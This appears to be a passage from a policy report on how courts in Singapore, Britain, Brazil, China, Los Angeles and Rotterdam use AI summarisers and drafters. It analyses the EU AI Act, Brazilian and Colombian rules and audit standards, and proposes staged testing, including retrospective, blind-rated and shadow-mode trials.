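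The courts then added a tool that summarises case documents, which they developed with Harvey, an American legal software company. Magistrates began using it on 10 September 2025, after what Batam News Asia (2025) calls extensive testing by the courts and Harvey. The parties got access on 2 December, according to Mothership's *Making small claims at S'pore State Courts* (2025). Starting with magistrates was sensible, because a magistrate who has to decide the case is more likely to notice a bad summary than someone who has never been to court. There is no known published error rate for the translations or the summaries.

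Singapore's courts sort AI uses by traffic-light colours. Translation and summaries are green, meaning purely assistive, according to the law firm TSMP. That label fits summaries less well than translation, because a summary can leave out the argument that decides a case. But the parties can use the summary tool too, so someone whose argument is missing may notice and tell the magistrate.

In England and Wales, HMCTS (2026), the agency that runs the courts, lists transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation as the uses it is exploring. Its main transcription tool, Justice Transcribe, turns speech at a hearing into text and structured notes. The government's Justice AI Unit reports that in early pilots in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, judges took fewer notes by hand and prepared decisions faster. The unit calls these results "pilot signals" and gives no figures.

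A study in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, should be more informative. Local Government Lawyer's *HMCTS to pilot AI transcription service for court records* describes a test of whether Justice Transcribe can meet the required accuracy standard while being cheaper and faster than the current transcription contractors. Transcripts are easy to score against the recording, but the score should separate harmless errors from serious ones, such as a misheard date that could make an appellant in an asylum case appear to contradict herself.

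Immigration judges are allowed to use a restricted version of Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to prepare hearings and write decisions, according to Eastern Eye. AI experts and barristers quoted there warn that current models are unreliable and need close monitoring. Judges in the courts and tribunals of England and Wales now have access to Copilot. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) concludes that AI deployment is "materially outpacing" independent evidence about its effects on the people the justice system serves.

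### Headnotes at Brazil's Supreme Federal Court

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court launched a writing tool called MARIA in December 2024. Correio da Manhã (2024) reported that one of MARIA's first tasks was to draft headnotes, the official summaries at the top of rulings. Lawyers and judges often cite the headnote without reading the ruling, so an error there can spread.

MARIA sends the winning judge's vote to Google's Gemini model, along with fixed instructions based on a national format for headnotes. Staff then edit the draft headnote. According to a developer cited in *Inteligência artificial generativa e a redação de ementas no Supremo Tribunal Federal* (Burgos, 2026), the court tracks response times, failed generations and text quality, but does not measure whether the headnotes are legally adequate. It learns of mistakes when users report them.

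Burgos tested this on 17 rulings about whether laws were constitutional. The court had published them shortly before it launched MARIA, so people had written the original headnotes. In October 2025 he had MARIA write new ones, and he marked both versions against the judge's vote on ten criteria. He rated 12 of MARIA's headnotes inadequate overall, compared with three of the human ones. The table shows how many of the 17 he found adequate on six of the criteria. The "thesis" is the legal rule that a ruling sets for later cases.

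| Criterion | Human headnotes | MARIA's headnotes |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the outcome faithfully | 13 | 14 |
| States the case, the question and the reasons | 11 | 12 |
| Contains no invented facts or law | 17 | 16 |
| Handles the thesis properly | 16 | 7 |
| Puts each point in the right place | 14 | 7 |
| Is clear and concise | 13 | 3 |

MARIA is less reliable on information than Burgos concludes. Burgos finds it weak only on communication, but in eight of its 12 inadequate headnotes it invented something, got the question or the reasons wrong, or wrote a thesis that did not fit the ruling. By Burgos's own marks, only one human headnote had a serious fault of this kind. MARIA's other four inadequate headnotes failed only on layout, heading or length.

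One of the eight was about substitute members of state courts of accounts, who are also called auditors. The Supreme Federal Court had held that they had no right to vote in the situation at issue. MARIA's thesis was that the substitutes' right to vote does not extend to auditors, which treats one post as two and implies that substitutes have the right the court had denied them. In another headnote, MARIA presented a passage from the government lawyers' opinion as the judge's own reasoning, because the judge had quoted it.

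Burgos counts only one instance of invention, which arose because the headnote format requires the date of each ruling cited. One vote cited several precedents by number alone, and MARIA made up dates for six of them. MARIA also presented publication dates as judgment dates in eight of the 12 headnotes where that mistake was possible. Burgos treats this as a citation fault rather than invention, although it also gives the reader a wrong date.

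Staff also made serious mistakes. For one ruling, they reused the headnote from a related case and left out one of the two questions the court had decided. MARIA covered both.

The developers made MARIA wordy on purpose because they thought a reviewer could delete surplus text more easily than add what is missing. That is a reasonable choice, since reviewers often overlook omissions. But it does not help with a wrong thesis, because the reviewer must first recognise that it is wrong.

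The sample had only 17 cases, so the true share of inadequate headnotes could be from about 44% to 90%. Burgos did all the marking. He tested raw drafts, so his results do not show how many errors remain after staff edit them.

MARIA also has a function that drafts decisions, but Luís Roberto Barroso, the court's president until September 2025, chose not to release it. He thought the matter was not yet mature and lacked a strict code of ethics, although he expected courts to use AI this way eventually.

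### Drafting decisions and reasons

Another Brazilian court, the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), had fewer reservations. The STJ, the highest court for most questions of federal statute, built a program called STJ Logos in-house and launched it in February 2025. Staff can ask it questions about a case file and have it draft a decision. The STJ reports that staff had used the program's main features in drafting 261,117 decisions by June 2026. That averages about 465 a month for each of the court's 33 judges' offices, or more than 20 every working day.

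The STJ also reports that offices using Logos for at least a quarter of their drafts issued about 25% more decisions in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2024. To see what this would require, suppose that an office's working hours stayed the same and that Logos caused the whole increase:

share of decisions drafted with Logos × time saved on each = 1 − 1/1.25 = 20%

An office that used Logos for exactly a quarter of its decisions would have had to save 80% of the time on each of those decisions to raise its output by 25% through Logos alone. An office that used it for half of its decisions would have had to save 40%, which is more plausible. Some of the increase may have other causes, such as simpler cases or more staff. The STJ could check this by publishing the change in output at offices that used Logos less. If their output rose by 15%, for example, Logos would probably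 explain only about 10 of the 25 percentage points.

The STJ's report gives no error rate. If 1% of the decisions contained a serious error that the judge's office missed, about 2,600 would be affected.

The Intermediate People's Court in Shenzhen, China, also reports figures for output but not for errors. Its system uses language models adapted to legal work and covers 85 procedures, from filing to drafting. Judges in the city handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, according to *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026). Courts in dozens of other Chinese cities are due to adopt the system.

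If we assume a judge works 2,000 hours a year, the time available for each case fell by about 80 minutes, from about four hours to 2.7. China Daily (2025) reports that the system cut document preparation from an hour to under five minutes. One such document per case would account for about 55 of the 80 minutes. The other 25 or so could come from better scheduling, easier cases or less careful reading.

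In Shenzhen, the judge makes an initial decision, a large language model writes reasons for it, and the judge then revises those reasons, according to *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025). Liu and Li argue that this pattern is typical and will last.

Other Chinese courts publish similar figures. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford notes that the high court in Hainan reports finishing judgments in half the time. A court in Suzhou tested drafting in 2023 on loan, labour and rental disputes. Unusually, it gave an accuracy figure, which was 70% according to Asia Business Daily's *A Country Where AI Writes Court Rulings*. Without knowing what counted as accurate, a reader cannot tell whether the other three drafts in ten had the wrong outcome or only needed rewording.

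Los Angeles County's Superior Court began a pilot in February 2026 with Learned Hand, a product that summarises motions, writes research memos and drafts orders. Judges can use it before they reach a decision. CalMatters reports that it combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six civil judges took part at first, according to Briefly's *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, and the software can imitate a judge's style using samples of their earlier writing.

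The contract is worth about $314,000 and includes a plan to assess the tool for criminal, family and probate cases, according to a summary in Abusive Discretion (2026). Riverside County is also testing the tool. The company's founder says that courts in ten states, including Michigan's Supreme Court, use the software, and that it checks every sentence of a draft order against the cited sources. Such a check would not find an argument that the draft leaves out.

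Staff at the same court helped Worledge and colleagues build their assistant for debt cases. There is no known test of Learned Hand comparable to their trial, even though drafting a ruling on a contested motion is much harder than checking whether a debt claim has a sworn declaration.

Rotterdam's district court used AI more narrowly, to structure and word the reasons for a criminal sentence but not to decide or weigh anything. According to Advocatie, the judges and a court lawyer reviewed the suggestions and entered no privacy-sensitive information. The trial covered one judgment, so it can show that the procedure is workable but not how often it goes wrong.

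| Deployment | Who sees the output | Known test of quality | Published results | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, translation and summaries | Magistrates and parties | By the courts and Harvey, no known results | Launch dates | Extended to parties, December 2025 |
| England and Wales, Justice Transcribe | Judges and staff | Crown Court accuracy study | Faster preparation, no figures | In pilots |
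| Brazil, MARIA headnotes | Judges' staff | Burgos, 17 cases | Errors by criterion, from Burgos | In use, with functions added in 2025 |
| Brazil, STJ Logos | Judges' staff | None known | Decisions drafted, change in output | In wide use |
| Shenzhen | Judges | None known | Cases per judge, drafting time | Due to spread to dozens of cities |
| Los Angeles, Learned Hand | Judges | None known | None known | In a pilot that may extend beyond civil cases |
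| Rotterdam, sentencing reasons | Judges and a court lawyer | Review of one judgment | A description of the procedure | Completed |

### How many judges use these tools?

CNJ, the council that oversees most Brazilian courts, covers 51 courts in its *Relatório de IA no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025). In late 2025, 33 of them had AI in operation, and another ten were developing, piloting or planning it. These figures include every kind of AI. In a February 2025 tally in Itabira Online, only about a dozen of at least 140 projects helped staff to write case documents, which suggests that drafting was then a small part of the total.

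IT staff gave 78% of the answers to the 2025 survey, and they may not know what judges do on their own. *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro*, an earlier study by Maranhão for the same council, found that in 2024 people in Brazil's courts mostly used generative AI occasionally, and increasingly turned to free public tools instead of those their courts provided. Some were unsure whether the rules allowed it and did not tell their colleagues or superiors. People who hide their use from a superior may also hide it from a survey, so self-reported figures are probably too low.

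According to Dutch network records, judges and court staff opened ChatGPT 3,000 to 4,000 times a month on official devices, even though the judiciary strongly discouraged it. The figures count visits, some of them by heavy users, so they can't be used to work out what share of judges used it. The Dutch courts have since introduced a tool called RechtspraakGPT, which *AI en rechtspraak* (Beekhof and de Kluiver, 2026) describes as recently in use.

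### The case for letting a model draft

Courts mostly justify these tools by their backlogs. In England and Wales, 104,400 asylum appeals were waiting when Eastern Eye reported on Copilot, nearly double the number a year earlier. The Dutch judiciary's strategy, *Verantwoord en innovatief* (Rechtspraak, 2025), lists a lasting shortage of judges, long delays and poor access to the law as problems that AI could ease. Delay harms people, such as a refugee who cannot bring her family over until a judge rules. A court could reasonably accept a few more errors to shorten a long queue, but it would have to know how many more errors the tool would cause.

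A second argument is that AI could make decisions more consistent. Legal Futures' *Introducing AI "should be next phase of tribunal reform"* reports that the Administrative Justice Council, which advises on UK tribunals, thinks AI could do this in routine, low-risk matters by pointing judges to relevant precedents. The council adds that AI cannot replace a judge's discretion. Models are not automatically consistent, however. In two cases with identical votes from Burgos's sample, MARIA wrote five paragraphs of reasons for one and eight for the other, and the longer version left out two important precedents that the shorter one cited.

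Access to justice is the strongest argument for Singapore's tools. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon considers it especially important in small claims, where people usually represent themselves. Tamil speakers, for example, can respond to the other side's evidence if they can read it in Tamil. This argument supports giving tools to the parties, but it doesn't show that judges should have a model draft their rulings.

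### The case against

Judges owe the parties reasons, and Burgos questions whether a language model can supply them. He argues that people can reconstruct human reasoning and the parties can contest it, but nobody can inspect or audit a language model's reasoning. One reply is that the parties contest the written reasons, which they can check regardless of who or what drafted them. Chubut's highest court took roughly this view when it held that judges need not disclose their tools.

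That reply leaves out how writing the reasons tests a judge's decision. A judge who has to explain why a claim fails may find that the explanation does not work, and change the decision. In Shenzhen, the judge decides first and the model then finds the arguments. This order protects the judge from anchoring on a model's proposal, but it removes much of that test, because a model can usually argue for whatever result it is given. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4o defended the same outcome on formal or on policy grounds, depending on the instructions. A judge in Shenzhen can still catch a bad decision when revising the reasons, but only by reading them as critically as an opponent would.

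A judge's use of a chatbot can also affect the parties' right to be heard. *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter* cites a 2024 case in which a Dutch judge used ChatGPT to estimate how long solar panels last. Parties can normally question a court-appointed expert's estimate before the judge relies on it, but if the judge asks a chatbot after the hearing, they first see the estimate in the judgment. Using a model only to reword the judge's reasons carries less of this risk, provided it adds no facts. Beekhof and de Kluiver also ask what is at stake when AI steers how a judge understands a case, which can happen when it summarizes the case, long before anyone drafts a ruling.

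Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, worries that AI-written tentative rulings could subtly sway a judge's thinking, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). The court's spokesman says the tool does not replace the judge's independent role. In California, the parties usually receive a tentative ruling before the hearing and can challenge it, a safeguard that most drafts lack. This safeguard works less well for people without lawyers. The experiments by Agudo and colleagues suggest that Hochman's worry is justified when judges see the draft before forming a view.

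Officials in Brazil and China give the same assurance as the one in Los Angeles. Herman Benjamin, who was president of the STJ when it launched Logos, said the program only supports the judges, who remain fully responsible (TJDFT quotes his position in a ruling). In March 2026, the president of China's Supreme People's Court insisted that AI's role in trials remain assistive, according to Caixin Global (2026).

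Those statements establish who is responsible for a decision, but not how long that person has to read it. An office at the STJ that finishes more than 20 AI-assisted decisions a day cannot give each one the attention that the rapporteur gave TBI's case. Many of these decisions are probably routine and need much less. But once a court expects the higher output, a judge who rejects drafts and reopens files will seem slower than colleagues who sign the drafts.

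## What do laws and professional rules require?

Most of the rules for AI in courts and audit offices make a person responsible for checking the output. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to test some systems before use, but this requirement does not start until December 2027 and may not cover every court of accounts. Under EU law, a system that drafts rulings is high-risk even if a judge reviews every draft, but in Brazilian courts such a system is low-risk if a judge reviews its drafts.

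### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its heaviest duties for *high-risk* systems, which it defines mainly by purpose. One such purpose, listed in point 8 of Annex III, is helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a case. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that help with either task is enough, even if the system recommends no outcome. Software for the parties' lawyers falls outside the category, but software for a court-appointed expert can fall inside it.

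Under the Act, a system is high-risk if its purpose is to assist a judge. This includes tools that court officials often defend as merely assistive. A system stays in the high-risk category even if a judge reviews its output, because the review does not change the system's purpose.

A developer can claim an exemption for a system that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, spots departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepares material for a later assessment. A system that profiles people can never be exempt. Developers who use the exemption must document their reasons and register the system. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, simplified the registration requirement but kept it.

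The Commission assesses linked programs as one system, so that nobody can avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. A program that only filled in INACIA's form of basic facts would probably be exempt, but it would be high-risk if it were the first step of a pipeline that drafts a ruling.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must log its operation automatically, and its instructions must state how accurate it is. The developer must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A public body that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it and must assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use.

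The developer must also test the system before anyone puts it into service, using metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand. An institution that commissions a system and runs it under its own name counts as the developer, so a court can have this duty.

The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum score, so INACIA's average F1 of 0.43 would not automatically fail. For court systems, the developer checks its own compliance without an outside certifier. It would still have to write down a threshold before the test and be ready to defend it to a regulator.

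### A later start, and longer for older systems

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for all the purposes in Annex III, because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide that compares the old and new texts, institutions must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. This duty already applies, whatever the system's level of risk.

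Under the Omnibus, a system that a court starts using before December 2027 can stay in service without meeting the new duties as long as its design does not change significantly. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave older systems meant for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply.

Lawyers will probably dispute whether replacing the language model counts as a significant change of design, since it can alter every draft while the rest of the software stays the same. Until that is clear, courts have some reason to launch early and delay updates, which is a poor incentive because it rewards them for skipping tests before launch and keeping an outdated model.

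### Testing on live cases in the EU

The Act requires testing before use, but developers can test on closed cases rather than live ones. Tests in what the Act calls real-world conditions must meet the requirements of *Article 60* (amended text, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The developer must write a plan, get the national regulator's approval and register the test. If the regulator does not answer within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an express answer. The test may last up to six months, or twelve with an extension. Qualified people must oversee it, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard what the system proposes.

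A six-month test is short for this kind of work because it would follow few cases from start to finish. TCU opened TBI's case in 2023 and ruled in mid-May 2024, so that case took at least four and a half months.

Consent is harder to obtain in a court than in most other places. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141* lists informed consent among the safeguards for people who take part in such a test, and each participant must receive a copy of a dated consent form. The Act counts only natural persons as participants, so a company like TBI would not have to consent, but an official facing a fine might. It is unclear whether the official "participates" if a system processes the file but nobody deciding the case sees the output. If the law requires consent, the test will exclude the cases in which people refuse, which may be the more contentious ones.

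### Is a court of accounts a judicial authority?

Point 8 also covers alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, and systems meant to influence elections. A court of accounts does neither, so point 8 applies to its systems only if it is a judicial authority, a term the AI Act does not define. The European Court of Auditors has no judicial powers, so it almost certainly falls outside point 8. Courts of accounts are harder to classify because they both audit and judge.

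The draft guidelines define a judicial authority as an independent body, established by law, that makes binding decisions in the administration of justice. This can include special tribunals but excludes competition authorities and similar bodies, even though they also decide cases. The classification depends on the function a body is performing, so the same body can be a judicial authority in one matter and not in another. The guidelines do not specify whether courts of accounts qualify, but they refer readers to the EU Court of Justice's rulings on what counts as a "court or tribunal", several of which concern courts of accounts.

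The fullest discussion is in the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber), 19 December 2012*, which found that Greece's Court of Auditors was not acting as a court when it considered a dispute over an employee's pay. The Court of Auditors had to approve the pay of a culture ministry employee who had missed 34 days for trade union business. Its commissioner at the ministry refused, the ministry insisted, and the dispute went to the Court of Auditors, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law. The Court of Justice declined to answer. It reasoned that the Court of Auditors was not a neutral third party because it was reviewing a refusal by one of its own members, that its decision would not be legally final, and that the employee was a "mere spectator" rather than a party. The judges contrasted this with the Court of Auditors' power to decide pension disputes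 and cases on officials' liability.

In *Associação Sindical dos Juízes Portugueses* (2018), the Court of Justice held that members of Portugal's Court of Auditors must have judicial independence to the extent that the Court of Auditors rules as a court on questions of EU law. It mentioned that such questions can arise when the Court of Auditors reviews procurement contracts in advance. But two months later, in *Secretaria Regional de Saúde dos Açores v Ministério Público* (2018), the Court of Justice rejected a question that had arisen in such an advance review of spending. In *Comune di Camerota* (2021), it rejected a question from a regional control section of Italy's Corte dei conti, which had no dispute before it.

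By this reasoning, a court of accounts is probably a judicial authority when it rules on an official's liability, but not when it audits or approves spending. Procurement complaints fall in between. If an EU country had a court of accounts that worked like TCU, its power to order that an auction be annulled would suggest a judicial function, but its complainants, like the Greek employee, would not automatically be parties.

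None of these rulings interprets the AI Act, so the question remains open. The Commission planned to adopt its final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*. Even once adopted, the guidelines will not bind the Court of Justice. A cautious court of accounts would treat a system as high-risk if liability cases are among its intended uses, because one listed purpose is enough to put the whole system in that category.

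### Brazil: review lowers the risk class

CNJ's Resolution 615 of 2025 binds most Brazilian courts. Under the resolution, a system is high-risk if it assesses evidence in a way that could influence the decision, or reaches conclusions about how the law applies to specific facts. Courts must carry out an impact assessment for such systems, audit them regularly and monitor them continuously. A system that drafts supporting text for a ruling is low-risk, provided the judge gives the instructions, supervises the work and settles the final version.

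STJ Logos would therefore probably count as low-risk, despite its wide use in drafting decisions. That classification depends on judges' supervision, which the STJ has not measured. If a judge signed drafts without reading them closely, the system would no longer qualify as low-risk, but no one would know to reclassify it.

The resolution is stricter about records. Judges may choose whether to mention generative AI in a ruling, but the court's internal system must log its use automatically. In Chubut, such a log would have shown the appeal judges that their colleague had used a chatbot, which they discovered only by chance, from the chatbot's remark.

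TCU is not part of the judiciary, so the resolution does not bind it. Its own guide to generative AI tells staff to verify output and protect restricted information. TCU's most demanding performance rule was in a contract, the technology order, which allowed it to end the project if a product missed the agreed minimum twice. The rule protected TCU as a buyer but gave the parties to a case no right to a tested system.

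Jornal de Brasília's *TCU reúne Três Poderes para fechar regras de uso da IA* (2026) reported that TCU's forum on 12 November 2026 was expected to produce a national commitment on ethical limits and data protection. The article was published the day before the forum, so it does not show whether anyone signed such a commitment or what it required.

The Comptroller General's Office (CGU) has newer and firmer rules. CGU is the internal auditor of Brazil's federal executive, whereas TCU audits it from outside. On 2 December 2026, ten days after publishing an audit that criticised how federal bodies govern AI, CGU issued a policy for itself. Queiroz (2026), in *CGU institui política de IA e preserva propriedade das soluções tecnológicas*, reports that CGU's units may develop their own tools but must put them through institutional checks on governance, security and technology before putting them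 into operation. CGU must also continuously evaluate the quality of the tools' results. Staff must review output in proportion to the risk, remain personally responsible and give their own reasons for decisions. Existing tools must comply within 180 days.

CGU's policy thus includes both a check before use and a responsible person, but Queiroz mentions no accuracy threshold. A technical validation could confirm that a tool is secure and stable without measuring how often it misses an allegation.

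### Rules about the judge's own reasoning

In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a judge's use of ChatGPT. The judge, in Cartagena, had to decide whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic child's treatment. He asked ChatGPT questions and included them in his ruling with its answers. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process because the judge had reached his decision on legal grounds before consulting ChatGPT. It also held that AI must not replace a judge's reasoning. It set out criteria for using AI, such as transparency, verification and privacy, and ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines.

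The Colombian approach fits the evidence that advice does more harm when people see it before they form a view. But a ruling rarely shows when the judge decided, and a judge who followed the chatbot could also claim to have decided first. The Colombian court also expects more openness about AI use than Chubut's highest court does.

England and Wales rely on guidance for judges, revised in October 2025. It accepts AI for summaries and administrative work but advises against using it for legal analysis or for research that the judge cannot verify. Judges are personally responsible for what they produce. They do not generally have to describe their preparatory work, so a party may never learn that a judge used AI.

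The interim guidance for US federal courts, from July 2025, is looser. It allows judges and staff to experiment, warns against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, and recommends that users independently verify all AI output. It also encourages courts to write their own policies and to consider whether to disclose AI use. Verifying the output would probably have exposed most of the errors in the rulings by Judges Wingate and Neals.

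UNESCO's guidelines for courts and tribunals, published in December 2025, address court administrations as well as individual judges. They recommend that courts assess an AI system's risks before adopting it and audit it afterwards. This is an advantage over guidance for judges alone, because only an institution has enough cases to measure how often a system leaves out a party's argument. A judge can check whether one draft cites a real ruling, but cannot work out that rate from a few drafts. However, the guidelines are voluntary, so courts can adopt only the easy parts.

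### What audit standards imply for AI output

The international standards for public auditors apply whether or not an auditor uses AI. INTOSAI, the organisation of supreme audit institutions, publishes them, and ISSAI 100 contains the basic principles. Auditors need evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. They must document their work in enough detail for an experienced auditor with no earlier knowledge of the audit to understand what they did, what they found and how they reached their conclusions. The institution must also supervise the work and control its quality.

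The signed contract, rather than a model's output, is therefore good evidence that an agency signed a contract on 3 March. The output is useful because it helps the auditor find the contract. Auditors can use a model this way for anything they can trace to a page.

When a model reports that it found nothing, an auditor cannot confirm the result by checking a single page. Suppose a tool searches hundreds of contracts and flags none for a missing guarantee. The auditor has to rely on the tool itself, and can do so only by knowing how many missing guarantees it usually overlooks. The standards do not explicitly require a test of the tool, but without one an auditor would struggle to show that such evidence is reliable.

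The documentation standard implies that auditors should keep the prompt, the list of files the model received, the model's version and its output. The prompt alone is not enough because running it again a year later may give a different answer. A supervisor also needs to see which statements the auditor compared with the sources. The editorial in the European Court of Auditors' 2026 journal calls reviewing AI output "daunting" because of its errors and volume. If an audit team generates more material than its supervisors can review, it will break the supervision standard even if every auditor is careful.

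### Three tools under the rules

The table shows how the EU and CNJ rules apply to three tools if a court uses them, and how the audit standards apply if an audit institution uses them.

| Tool | EU AI Act | CNJ Resolution 615 | Audit standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription of hearings | Not high-risk | Low-risk, with a final human check | The recording is the evidence |
| Admissibility checker | High-risk if it goes beyond technical checks | Probably high-risk if it reaches the conclusion itself | Each answer needs a source in the file |
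| Drafter of proposed rulings | High-risk, no exemption | Low-risk if the judge instructs, supervises and finalises | Each finding needs evidence outside the draft |

The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, which presents the Commission's draft examples, does not class speech-to-text programs as high-risk, although it accepts that transcript errors may affect fundamental rights. The Act classifies systems by their purpose, not by how much damage a mistake can do, so a court in the EU could adopt a transcription tool without the Act's accuracy test. A tool that also summarised the key arguments could count as high-risk.

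A system that recommends whether to admit a case qualifies for the exemption only if it makes purely technical checks, even if staff review its recommendation. The draft examples treat verifying fees and powers of attorney as administrative work, so much of the Polish tool for procurement appeals would qualify. INACIA's checker would not, because it also judged whether a complaint had some supporting evidence and involved a public interest.

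**Drafting.** The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include those that write only part of a ruling, in particular the reasons. Such a system would therefore still be high-risk if the judge decided first, as in Shenzhen, although deciding first would help under the Colombian ruling. A program that only improves the style of a judge's own text is exempt. AssertIA's drafting agents do more than that, since they build a legal argument for the auditor's view.

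One exemption covers programs that compare a judge's finished draft with the case file and list facts the draft does not address, as long as they do not suggest how to resolve them. Such a program could be especially useful because reviewers often miss omissions. But if a developer built the same check into a drafting system, the Commission would probably treat the combination as high-risk.

The draft guidelines are less convincing on timelines. They exclude from the category a tool that reconstructs the order of events from the evidence, on the ground that it only organises material. But someone has to choose which events to include. A timeline of TBI's auction that left out the two replies to the appeals would have hidden the fact that decided the case.

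### A test or a responsible person?

| Rule | Does it bind? | Before use | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Test against thresholds set in advance | Overseers with power to override |
| CNJ Resolution 615 | Yes, for most Brazilian courts | Impact assessment if high-risk | The judge |
| CGU policy | Yes, within CGU | Institutional validation | The official, who must give their own reasons |
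| Colombia, T-323 | Yes, as a court ruling | No general test | The judge |
| England and Wales, judicial guidance | Guidance | No general test | The judge |
| US federal courts, interim guidance | Guidance, plus any local policy | No general test | The user |
| UNESCO guidelines | Voluntary | Risk assessment recommended | The judge and the court |
| INTOSAI audit standards | Professional standard | No explicit test of the tool | The auditor and supervisors |

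Only the EU AI Act clearly requires a developer to set performance thresholds and test against them before use. An impact assessment can identify the risk that a system will omit a defence, yet not measure how often this happens. Under most of the other rules, a court can lawfully use a drafting system with an unknown error rate, as long as a judge signs the result. The losing party then has someone to hold responsible, but only after finding the error.

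## How should a system be tested before it is relied on in live cases?

An institution should test a drafting system in stages, starting with closed cases, where errors harm nobody, and use it on live cases only after it has passed the earlier tests. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out a similar six-stage process for AI tools that help doctors choose heart drugs, from tests on old records, through silent use in the clinic, to a randomised trial and later monitoring. But researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of the 1,357 AI medical devices that the US regulator had authorised by December 2025, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026).

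The table adapts the sequence to an institution such as TCU. The conditions in the last two columns are suggestions, and the institution would have to set a numerical threshold for each before the stage begins.

| Stage | Can show | Cannot show | Begin when | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Common errors on closed cases | How the system handles new files | Staff have defined a serious error and drawn a random sample | Serious errors exceed the limit |
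| Blind rating by several experts | Whether drafts are as good as human ones | Whether auditors catch the errors | Raters mostly agree on practice examples | Machine drafts have clearly more serious errors than human ones |
| Shadow mode | Errors on current files, with their bad scans and missing annexes | Any effect on auditors | The system can process confidential files securely | Errors are well above those on closed cases, or the output reaches those deciding |
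| Pilot with volunteers | How auditors use the system | The effect on average staff | Auditors can trace each statement to the file | Serious errors in signed instructions exceed the limit |
| Random assignment | The effect on time, errors and proposals | Very rare errors | The trial is large enough, and nobody knows which way of working is better | An independent monitor finds clear harm |
| Staged extension | Rare errors and changes over time | A clean comparison, once everyone has the system | The trial found a benefit and no unacceptable rise in errors | Rechecks exceed the limit, or the model changes without a test |

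### Closed cases

A retrospective test takes little work to set up because the files and the human decisions already exist. But those decisions may have been in the model's training data. In both TCU cases described earlier, the rapporteur copied the auditors' instruction into the published ruling, so the text the model's output would be compared with is public. A model trained on that ruling could reproduce the auditor's proposal from its training data, which it could not do for a new complaint.

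The safest remedy is to use cases that TCU decided after the developers collected the model's training data. If TCU has too few of these, it can compare scores on older and newer cases. A sharp drop on the newer cases would suggest that the model had remembered some of the older ones, although the newer cases might also be harder. TCU also has to remove the rulings in the test cases from the collection that the system searches.

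Choosing easy cases, as INACIA's testers did, also makes a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose that 70% of complaints are simple and 30% complex, and that a system makes serious errors in 2% of the simple ones and 20% of the complex ones. Its overall error rate is 7.4%, but a test on only simple cases would show 2%. Testing on a random sample of all complaints avoids this problem. The institution can add extra complex cases to study them more closely, as long as it reports those results separately.

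### Several experts instead of one answer

A test that treats one auditor's text as the only correct answer counts every reasonable alternative as an error. Worledge and colleagues had three law students independently assess each case in their audit of debt cases in Los Angeles, and took the majority view. The first two assessments matched in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the legal requirement.

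High agreement can be misleading when nearly all cases meet a requirement, because two careless reviewers who approve everything will agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this and is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. On the balance of the debt, the students agreed in 92% of cases but had a kappa of only 0.50, so a single student's answer would have been an unreliable standard.

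Experts disagree more about the quality of legal writing. When Mehmood and colleagues asked two experienced Pakistani lawyers which of two opinions by the same judge was better, the lawyers agreed in 73% of comparisons.

Averaging the human answers is only a partial solution. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences proposed by models with the average sentence that judges gave. All the models were closer to that average than the judges were, and the paper presents this as a sign that models can sentence more accurately. But if judges are too harsh on average, a model that matches their average is too harsh as well.

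For TCU, raters could read the case file and list its allegations before they see any draft. They would then assess machine and human drafts in the same format, without knowing which is which. For each draft, they would mark unsupported statements and missing allegations, and say whether a competent auditor could defend the proposal. Assessing the human drafts would also give TCU an error rate for its own auditors.

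### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the system processes live cases, but the people deciding them do not see its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a hospital test of this kind. The software assessed current X-rays, but radiologists and other clinicians could not see its results. The researchers reviewed those results afterwards.

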